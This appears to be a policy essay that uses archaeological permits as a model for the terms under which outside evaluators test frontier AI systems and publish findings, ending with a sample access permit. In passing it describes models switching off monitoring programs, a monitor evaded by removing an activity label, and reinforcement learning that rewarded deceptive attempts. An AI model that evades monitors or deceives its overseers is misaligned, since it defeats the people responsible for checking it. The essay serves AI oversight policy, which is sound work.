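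Readers lose little when a report leaves out the coordinates. The report can still name the district and include the drawings, dates and descriptions that other archaeologists need to check its conclusions. The SCA already has the full map from the mission's application. The same reasoning applies to geophysical surveys, which can show what is still buried. Missions must give the SCA a copy of the results, but there are good reasons not to publish the most detailed plans before anyone has excavated or secured the area.

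Archaeologists can also reasonably delay announcing a find until the find is safe. For movable objects this should take hours, since they must reach a locked storeroom the same day. A tomb may take longer, because the mission has to protect it where it stands. Archaeologists also need time to test their interpretations, which is why the law gives them years to publish.

Keeping a location secret does little to protect a famous site, or to protect any site from residents who already know the ground. Everyone knew where Tutankhamun's tomb was, and The Times published what Carnarvon kept from other newspapers. His contract with the newspaper hid nothing a thief could have used, though it may have spared Carter some interruptions.

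## Company secrecy and the publication of AI safety findings

An Egyptian permit requires a mission to publish what it finds, so an archaeologist who leaves a dig unpublished for twenty years has broken a rule. Contracts between AI companies and evaluators usually allow publication only after the company has reviewed the text, and they rarely penalise an evaluator for publishing nothing. An evaluator that withholds a worrying test result for just as long has therefore probably kept to its contract.

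Egypt also controls what missions announce, but this mostly affects timing, and missions must still publish in full. An AI company's review, by contrast, can permanently remove a finding. This is partly because Egypt keeps the objects and loses nothing when missions publish them, while a company can lose money if a rival learns how it trains its models.

### From approval to redaction

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains the most detailed public evidence of the older terms, in excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers could use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but OpenAI had to approve each text in writing before it was published. OpenAI said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy gives a company more power than it may appear to, because many disputes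 about a safety finding are about what the facts mean.

The agreement defined confidential information very broadly, to include what testers learned about OpenAI's business and technology, their own work product and the terms of the agreement. Testers therefore needed permission even to tell readers what conditions they had worked under.

The definition also covered all output from non-public models. A model counted as non-public if OpenAI had not released it by the tester's proposed publication date, and this applied to each saved version separately. If OpenAI judged a model too dangerous to release, or kept it for its own staff, the test results stayed confidential, and the public has few other ways to learn about such models.

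One contract excerpt ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also allowed disclosures that a law or court required, as long as the tester tried to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If a new law required evaluators to report serious dangers to a regulator, a contract with this exception would not prevent them from doing so.

Under these terms, OpenAI reviewed and approved reports on its models that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular then published. Readers can't tell from these reports whether OpenAI refused to approve anything.

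In September 2026 both leading companies promised more freedom. Days after Amodei's pledge on publication, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's principles for outside assessments, which Lama Ahmad wrote, were more guarded. Under them, assessors should be able to reach their own conclusions about OpenAI's safeguards, but companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions, Constantin reported.

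Three weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to these sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

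The companies confirmed part of this in their replies. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. New evaluators must let Anthropic check and approve their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any substantial cuts.

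Anthropic's reason would justify letting it comment on a draft. A new firm could easily mistake an abandoned experiment for a product, and Anthropic could correct that in writing. A right to approve the report gives Anthropic much more control, and it applies to the firms with the least experience of disagreeing with Anthropic. Even established evaluators have less freedom than Anthropic implied in its reply, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in METR's November assessment.

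### Trade secrets and the overlap with risk

The companies say they worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters reported that two measures were under discussion. Company employees could observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

Companies reasonably worry that outside evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, but control over publication does little to prevent this, because someone who wanted to help a rival would not put the secret in a public report. Cooling-off periods and limits on working for two companies at once would work better. The limits should apply to individuals, because a ban on whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few others could replace it. Company observers are harder to accept, because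 an employee who is questioned in front of one will probably tell the evaluator less.

Control over publication addresses a different danger, that the report itself will reveal something valuable. Evaluators have a serious objection to this control. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic is probably an example, because how much Anthropic's models speed up its own research is central to the risk, and a competitor such as OpenAI would presumably want to know it.

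### What evaluators asked for and what they got

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, before most of these negotiations became public. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, all in a personal capacity. Besides rules on ownership and payment, they set these minimum conditions:

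- Evaluators keep full editorial control.
- They disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the evaluation, and companies limit non-disclosure agreements so that they can.
- They can communicate promptly and without a filter with the company's board and other oversight bodies.
- They can release findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process. The process may protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.
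- They have protection from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- They get the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can speak candidly to relevant staff one to one.

Many signatories evaluate AI systems for a living and would benefit from these terms, but the terms still concede a good deal to the companies. Intellectual property is one of the permitted grounds, so the overlap that Reuters' source described remains. "Time-limited" also seems to refer to how long the company may take to review, which leaves open how long a cut lasts.

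Two months later, Steinhardt's organisation accepted weaker terms from OpenAI. They were nevertheless a clear improvement on the excerpts of 2025.

| | OpenAI's excerpts, 2025 | Transluce's agreement, 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum's letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's power over the text | Written approval before publication | Advance copy and requests for redactions | Time-limited redaction process |
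| Grounds for cuts | Confidentiality and factual accuracy | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Five listed interests |
| Results from unreleased models | Confidential | No publication of results on internal-only models | No special exception |
| Terms of the evaluation | Confidential | Transluce may describe them | Evaluators should disclose them |

The phrase "other non-public information" could cover almost everything, since evaluators are embedded to see what the public can't. Transluce acknowledged that redactions could keep it from sharing the full evidence for its claims. It can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

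Apollo Research negotiated narrower grounds for redaction with OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess, and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

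Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what employees tell it in conversation. Either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo must establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But an employee's account is most useful when the company disputes it, and asking for attestation may reveal who has been talking. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

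### Five kinds of information

Much of the argument over publication comes from treating everything a company would like to hide as one kind of secret. The remedies proposed in this table are based on how much harm disclosure does and how long the harm lasts.

| Information | Nearest equivalent in archaeology | Harm from disclosure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A mission's temporary exclusive right to publish | Rivals copy expensive research | Redact the method, publish the result, review the cut later |
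| Security-sensitive details | The exact location of an unguarded site | Attackers exploit a weakness | Delay until the company has fixed it, up to a limit |
| Personal data | Almost none | Customers or staff lose their privacy | Permanent redaction |
| Dangerous capabilities | None | Someone uses the information to hurt people | Publish the finding, send full details to a government body |
| Embarrassing results | Evidence that officials neglected a monument | Lost sales or reputation | None |

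Trade secrets are the hardest to handle because a company can call almost any technical detail valuable. An evaluator can often remove the part a rival would copy and keep the part the public needs. For example, a report could state that a change to the rewards made a model more deceptive, and by how much, without giving the formula. If the figure itself is secret, a range may be enough. Trade secrets in OpenAI's excerpt had no end date, whereas an archaeologist's lead over other scholars ends after five years. AI techniques age quickly, so a company that wants a cut to last longer than a year should have to justify it again.

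Security-sensitive details include gaps in a company's monitoring and ways to access the model's weights. Delaying their publication works well, as it did in METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring. Archaeologists similarly wait to publish a find until it is safe. The delay may need to be longer in AI, because future models could learn from public text how an earlier monitor failed. But an open-ended delay would reward a company for leaving the weakness unfixed. After a fixed period, the evaluator should be able to say that a serious gap exists, without explaining how to exploit it.

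**Personal data** should cause few disputes. A transcript may contain a customer's medical history or an employee's complaint about a colleague, but a report rarely needs to name either person. Archaeologists have less need to protect privacy because the people they identify have usually been dead for centuries. The one difficult case is a decision by a senior executive. The report can give the executive's role, because readers may need to know how high in the company the decision was made.

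Dangerous capabilities have no parallel in excavation, because a report on a tomb doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The finding that a model can give working instructions for making a pathogen should be made public, but the transcript containing those instructions never should. If customers already have the model, the company may need a short time to strengthen its safeguards before the finding is published.

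Biologists have faced the problem of sharing dangerous findings safely. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key methods out of papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals, and to give the details only to people who needed them. Governments had no ready way to decide who those people were, and the board reversed its advice in March 2012 after the researchers had revised their papers. An AI contract should therefore name the recipient of the full details before testing begins. The UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office are obvious candidates.

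Secrecy rules don't need to protect a company from embarrassment. But an embarrassing result often contains confidential information too, which gives the company a respectable reason to cut it. One test of that reason is whether the company has published the same sort of detail when the results were good. If its system cards give pass rates for a series of tests, it can hardly claim that the failure rate on the same tests is confidential.

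### How true sentences can mislead

Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests that each give a model the opportunity to switch off a monitoring program. The model fails three of them by switching it off. The company asks the evaluator to remove two of the failures because they show how the monitor works, so the published report describes eight tests and one failure. Every sentence in the report is true, but a reader will calculate a failure rate of 12.5 per cent instead of the real 30 per cent.

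Better wording would correct this without revealing anything about the monitor:

| What the report states | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Seven passes and one failure | A failure rate of 12.5 per cent, which is wrong |
| Seven passes, one failure and two results withheld | A failure rate between 10 and 30 per cent |
| Ten tests and three failures, with details of two withheld | The correct rate of 30 per cent, though not what happened in two of the failures |

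The company's security reason applies only to the details, so it doesn't justify hiding the number of failures. Evaluators should refuse any cut that changes a total, unless the total itself would reveal something dangerous.

How much the missing failures matter depends on what the company has claimed. If it claims that its model never interferes with monitoring, one published failure disproves the claim, and the two unpublished ones add little. If it claims that interference is rare, the difference between one failure in eight tests and three in ten could determine whether the claim holds, though even ten tests are too few to measure the rate precisely.

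The two missing failures could also have shown a pattern, whereas a single failure looks like an accident. If all three happened when the model had been working for more than a day, engineers would have reason to suspect that long tasks are dangerous and would know where to look next.

Transluce's terms could produce a result like this without anyone asking for a redaction. If two of three failures came from an internal-only model, the agreement would keep both out of the public report. Transluce has announced the restriction, but someone who sees only a headline about one failure in eight won't know about it.

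A company can also mislead readers by cutting a test's conditions from an evaluator's report. A finding of no deception means much less if readers don't know that the evaluator had only four days and could not read the model's raw reasoning. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports specify the claim a test was designed to examine. According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles also require a safety case, the company's structured argument that it manages a risk adequately, to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. A company that accepts this standard for its own argument has little reason to omit the same information from an evaluator's report.

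### Who decides when the two sides disagree

Under a **company veto**, as in OpenAI's excerpts of 2025, the evaluator can't publish without the company's consent. The best argument for a veto is that it may lead to deeper access, because a company that can stop publication has less to fear from opening its records. The evaluator can then write a frank private report, and the company can fix the problems it describes. But the company also decides whether the public learns of its mistakes. Apollo and Transluce have the right to explain the effect of cuts, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid unfair ones. This works only if the evaluator is willing to embarrass a company it relies on for future access.

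The effect of a private report also depends on what its readers do with it. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in development decisions. Sending the full text to a company's board is useful, but the board could read it and change nothing, and the public would never find out.

An independent arbiter would read the disputed passage and decide whether it fits one of the permitted grounds. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee over redactions as well, but the committee is not an outside body, and Transluce's announcement gives no deadline for the committee's answer. An outside arbiter would be fairer, but one more person would know the secret. A company could also delay publication by disputing every page. To discourage this, the evaluator should be free to publish the undisputed parts immediately, and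 the company should pay for each challenge it loses.

Under **publication by default**, the company has a deadline, after which the evaluator publishes its findings and notes anything it has left out. Security researchers have long used a similar rule for software flaws. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for such flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix one and then publishes the details whether or not a fix is ready.

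When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its disclosure policy allows it in certain circumstances to inform government bodies or the public without the maker's consent, and does not commit it to strict publication timelines. Comparing this with an embedded evaluator's position is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because the evaluator has seen secrets under an agreement, while an outsider who finds a flaw may never have promised the maker anything. But the policy does show that OpenAI accepts that a company responsible for a flaw should not always decide when others hear about it.

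Whether an evaluator should publish or withhold a disputed passage by default depends on which mistake would be worse. Instructions for a weapon can't be taken back once published, but an evaluator that wrongly withholds them for another month can still publish them later. Security-sensitive details and dangerous capabilities should therefore stay out of the report until an arbiter has ruled, while the evaluator publishes the finding itself in general terms. If a company objects that a passage reveals a trade secret, the evaluator should publish it when the deadline passes unless the company has taken it to the arbiter by then, because the harm to the company is real but mostly financial, and the company has the knowledge and motive to act in time. Personal data can stay out permanently, and a complaint that a result is embarrassing should not delay publication.

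The deadline should run from the day the evaluator delivers its draft, because a company could postpone any later starting point, such as the end of its own review. Thirty days would usually be enough for a company to read a report and mark its objections, though a serious flaw may take longer to fix. If a model goes on sale within those thirty days, buyers should at least learn before the release that an evaluator has reported an unresolved danger.

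Findings about models used only inside a company also need a publication deadline. A permanent ban on publishing them would let a company avoid scrutiny by never releasing the model, even if thousands of its staff used it every day. Secrecy could end six months after employees start using the model for ordinary work, with the usual exceptions for security and dangerous capabilities.

The note on omissions should give the reason for each cut, who requested it and whether it affects the conclusions. For the ten tests of the monitoring program, the evaluator could write that the model failed three, that the company asked the evaluator to withhold the details of two for security reasons, and that the arbiter agreed to keep them confidential until the company had repaired the monitor.

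## A sample access permit tested on three cases

A company and its evaluators have to settle access, security, payment and publication in one contract, and rules that look sensible separately can conflict. The sample permit below combines such rules for an imaginary engagement in which four evaluators spend six weeks testing one safety claim about an unreleased model.

### Existing agreements and standards

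Nobody appears to have published a complete model contract for outside access to frontier AI systems. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for such access and described companies' decisions as ad hoc. That September, GovAI recommended contract templates so that the two sides would not have to start from nothing each time. It set out the main options for such a contract but did not draft one.

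AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, comes closest to a common set of rules. SecureBio, among its first users along with METR and Transluce, has published its own practices under the standard, which illustrate what it requires. Developers see SecureBio's reports early and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions, and often publishes its own report to keep its findings from being taken out of context. It also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the questions it has shared.

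Developers have written their own accounts of how outside testing should work. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described its members' practices. The Forum expects outsiders to confirm a company's results, check them with independent methods or supply missing expertise. OpenAI's protocols of November 2026 cover much of what a permit needs, including disputes, cooling-off periods and publication. But OpenAI wrote them for its own premises, and SecureBio's practices bind only itself.

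### The permit

The company in this example claims that reinforcement learning did not reward its new model for deceiving its overseers. This is a narrower version of one of the four claims that Apollo Research wants every developer to make. The company plans to release the model on the Friday of the sixth week.

All the figures in the permit are illustrative. The company gets ten working days to review the report, less than the thirty days that would suit a larger assessment, because the evaluators are testing only one claim.

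1. **Licensor.** A panel of three approves the permit before the company signs it. The company and the evaluators choose one member each, and those two choose the third. Once work starts, only the panel can narrow or end the permit. *Adapted: Egypt's Permanent Committee also approves each dig, but it belongs to the body that issues the licence.*
2. **Team.** The permit names four evaluators, none of whom owns shares in the company. The company has five working days to reject anyone on security grounds, with written reasons, and the evaluators choose the replacement. Only the team may see confidential material. *Adapted: Egypt also checks every member of a mission, but it can reject an application without giving reasons.*
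3. **Scope.** The evaluators test the company's claim. They may examine any record of the final reinforcement learning run and follow up anything unexpected there. They will read at least 1,000 of the model's attempts at its training tasks, half of them chosen at random. *Taken over: an Egyptian permit also fixes the boundaries and a minimum amount of work, and lets the mission record whatever it finds.*
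4. **Access level.** From the first day, the evaluators can query the finished model and ten saved versions, and read the models' raw reasoning and the training records on the company's machines. They can't change the model or copy its weights. The company's access policy, as it stands on the day of signing, forms part of the permit. If the company causes a delay, the work lasts that much longer. *Adapted: Egypt lets some missions copy inscriptions without digging, much as this clause lets evaluators read without changing anything.*
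5. **Supervision.** Security staff receive automatic warnings of unusual activity, such as a large file transfer. The full logs open only with two keys, one of which the evaluators hold. No manager sits in on interviews with employees. *Adapted: the two keys come from the two seals on an Egyptian storeroom, but an Egyptian inspector watches the work itself, which would show the company what the evaluators suspect.*
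6. **Serious findings.** Evaluators who find a dangerous capability tell the company's head of safety within 12 hours, and send the details to a named government institute within 24. Before any release, the head of safety decides in writing what to do. If the company releases the model with the danger unresolved, the evaluators may announce that fact without the details. *Adapted: an Egyptian mission must also report a discovery at once, but the SCA then decides when the public hears about it.*
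7. **Funding.** The company pays the whole cost to the panel before work starts. The panel pays the evaluators half after three weeks and half when they deliver their draft, whatever it concludes. The report states the amount. *New: Egyptian missions pay for their own work.*
8. **Publication.** The evaluators deliver a draft within ten working days of finishing. The company then has ten working days to request cuts, in a single list, to protect trade secrets, security, personal data or the public. The panel rules on disputed cuts within ten more. The evaluators publish within 90 days of finishing and note every cut. *Adapted: Egypt gives missions five years, but the results of an AI test can be out of date within months.*
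9. **Sanctions.** The company can suspend an evaluator at once if it suspects a leak or theft. The suspension lapses unless the company gives written reasons within two working days. An evaluator who reports an honest mistake within 24 hours keeps their access. The company can't punish anyone for a conclusion, or for using a legal right to report wrongdoing. The published report lists every breach by either side. *Adapted: Egypt can also suspend a mission for a violation, but its rules set no penalty for the licensor.*
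10. **Appeal.** Either side can take a dispute to the panel, which hears both and rules in writing within ten working days. *New: Egypt's regulations give a mission no right to a hearing or an appeal.*

### Where the permit departs from other proposals

Anthropic already bans its evaluators from owning shares, and Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company.

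Funding is less settled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture for its embedded evaluators while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. Paying evaluators through a panel is a small step in that direction, but it would not suit METR, which refuses money from AI companies. The permit should therefore also let evaluators bring their own funding.

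The largest departure is the length of the work. GovAI recommends that evaluators stay continuously, partly because a company's systems change so quickly that the findings from a short visit soon go out of date. It notes that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Six weeks is long enough to test one claim about a finished training run, but too short to check how the company uses the model afterwards.

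GovAI would also involve a government only when a concern is particularly serious or unresolved and the company's own procedures have failed. Under the sample permit, findings of dangerous capabilities go to a government institute within a day, because the company could release the model before anyone knew whether those procedures had worked. Companies may dislike this, especially if they don't trust the government. But the permit names the institute, so they can at least refuse an unsuitable one before signing.

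### A dangerous capability two days before release

At ten on Wednesday morning in the sixth week, an evaluator reading the training records finds that the model wrote a working attack on software that controls water pumps. The team is testing a claim about deception, but the scope clause lets it investigate the attack because it found the attack in the agreed records. The company plans to release the model at ten on Friday morning.

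| Who must act | Deadline | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators tell the head of safety | Wednesday, 10 p.m. | The report records their breach |
| The evaluators send the details to the government institute | Thursday, 10 a.m. | The report records their breach, and the company can send the details itself |
| The head of safety decides whether to delay the release, restrict the model or go ahead | Friday, 10 a.m., or sooner if the company moves the release forward | The evaluators can announce an unresolved danger if the company releases the model |

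The evaluators would have trouble confirming the finding in two days. They could ask the finished model to repeat the attack, but a refusal would prove little. For this reason, SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. The access clause should also cover such a version, at least after a serious finding.

Nobody in this case can stop the release. The institute has not signed the permit and may have no legal power over the company. Even a regulator with that power would struggle to use it by Friday. The evaluators can only embarrass the company, which might prefer a bad headline to a delay.

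An automatic delay of five working days would protect the public better. But it would also let four outsiders impose a very expensive delay because of a mistake, so few companies would sign a voluntary permit with this rule. As a compromise, the permit could delay the release only if the panel confirmed the danger within a day, but at least one member would need the right technical skills. A law could instead impose the delay on every company, so that none would fall behind its rivals by accepting it.

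### A finding that reveals a training method

Suppose the evaluators conclude instead that the company's claim is false. Their draft explains that late in the run the company began using a second model to grade attempts from short summaries. After that, the share of high-reward attempts that were deceptive rose from 1 to 6 per cent. The company objects that the passage reveals its grading method.

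The company has ten working days after receiving the draft to identify the words it wants removed and explain how a rival could use them. If it misses the deadline, the evaluators publish the passage unchanged. Otherwise they can offer a version that leaves out the method: "A change in grading raised the share of deceptive attempts among those with high rewards from 1 to 6 per cent." Readers can still see that the claim is false and roughly why.

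If the company rejects that version too, the panel has ten working days to decide. It might find that even the word "grading" reveals too much and allow only "a change during training". If the panel is late, the evaluators should publish the most general version on time and add the rest when the panel rules. The draft, review and ruling take six weeks, which leaves almost seven weeks of the 90 days.

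Other developers may be grading attempts in the same way, and their models could be learning to deceive too. Rivals may therefore need to be warned about something the company considers a trade secret. The permit doesn't provide for this, because its terms count a rival's knowledge only as a loss to the company. It could allow the government institute to read the full passage and warn other developers without naming the company, though some of them might guess which company it was.

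Existing agreements have given companies more control. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms, according to GovAI. METR's first Frontier Risk Report also left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

GovAI also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings, leaving only the purpose and dates of the work public. It thinks the clause might persuade more companies to take part, but recommends guarantees that companies can't block findings. The sample permit omits the clause because the company in this case would almost certainly use it.

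### A transcript shown to a colleague

In the fourth week, an evaluator can't tell whether the model's reasoning in one transcript shows deception or confusion. During a video call, she points her phone at the screen to show the transcript to a more experienced colleague at her organisation who is not on the team. The company's machines block file transfers, but they can't prevent this.

The evaluator has broken the permit, but she keeps her access if she tells the company within 24 hours, because this was an honest mistake. Someone who had sold the transcript would not have this protection. Her colleague should confirm in writing that he has no copy and will not discuss what he saw. If she says nothing and the company finds out, it can suspend her at once but must give written reasons within two working days. She can then appeal to the panel, which has ten working days to decide whether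 she may return. If the company gives no reasons, the suspension lapses. The other three evaluators keep working throughout.

How serious the leak is depends on the transcript and the colleague. A colleague embedded at a competitor would be much more worrying than one who works only on biology, and the first might have to stay away from related work at the competitor for several months. If the transcript contained a customer's data, the company might also be legally required to tell the customer. The permit should therefore require her to describe exactly what her colleague saw.

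This case also shows a fault in the team clause. Apollo Research aims to share sensitive information with as few people as practical, which supports a small team. But GovAI suggests that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings, because evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a long time may become too sympathetic to them. The sample permit forbids that review, so it should name a fifth person, cleared in advance, who can read disputed transcripts on the company's premises.

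### How the permit could fail

A company could follow most of these clauses and still prevent a useful evaluation. The simplest way would be to delay access, for example by providing laptops on the first day but the training records in the fourth week. The permit would extend the evaluation to make up the lost time, but by then customers would already have the model. A suspension could have a similar effect, since the notice and appeal can take 12 of the evaluator's 30 working days.

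The report should list the date of each request and the date the evaluators received what they asked for. If the company's own researchers get the same records in an hour and the evaluators wait two weeks, security is unlikely to be the reason for the delay. The six weeks should begin only after the evaluators have opened one example of every kind of record.

**A scope that is too narrow** is harder to notice, because the evaluators may do everything the permit requires and still find nothing. Some of the risk is that a random sample can miss rare behaviour. If the company rewarded one deceptive attempt in every 500, a sample of 500 would miss them all about 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 1,500 about 5 per cent of the time. The permit's minimum is therefore too low for rare behaviour, and the report should state how rare a problem the sample could have detected.

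The claim being tested can also be too narrow. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, the monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label, and with it the monitoring. An evaluator with a permit to test only whether the monitor caught bad behaviour in the activity it covered would have missed this. In another case that GovAI describes, Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a version of Claude that was strongly inclined to join a simulated Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who could only check the results of those tests might have reported no problem.

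*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes whether a company follows its safety rules from whether those rules are adequate. A permit for checking one claim has the same limit, since the claim can be true and the model still dangerous. Signs of trouble would be a long list of requests that the company refused as out of scope, particularly if they all concerned the same system, or a later incident in an area just outside the permit.

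**Repeated objections** could delay publication even though the company must send them in a single list. The company could list 200 objections, which would require the panel to decide 20 each working day, or it could object again whenever the evaluators reworded a passage. A large number of objections would be a warning sign, as would a high share rejected by the panel. Objecting to most of the unfavourable findings and hardly any of the favourable ones would be a stronger sign. Besides charging the company for objections it loses, the permit should allow it to object only to the new words in a reworded passage.

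The most serious weakness is that the licensor depends on the company. The company chooses one member of the panel, pays for the panel's work, and can refuse to accept the same people next time. The third member, who will often have the deciding vote, may therefore favor the company in the hope of being reappointed. A panel that always agreed with the company would look suspicious, but the company might deserve to win every time if it objected only with good reason. Readers can judge this only if the panel publishes its reasons, with the secrets removed. The panel should also disclose how much of each member's income comes from AI companies, and whether any member later took a job with one. Having a regulator or pooled fund appoint all three members would remove most of the problem.

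Even an independent panel could not make a company apply for a permit. GovAI warns that companies may be more willing to commission one-off assessments when they expect favourable results. A company could use the sample permit only for its safest models and say nothing about the others, and every published report would still be accurate. Comparing the models it had released or used internally with those it had let outsiders examine would show which ones it had left out, but only if the company disclosed its internal models.
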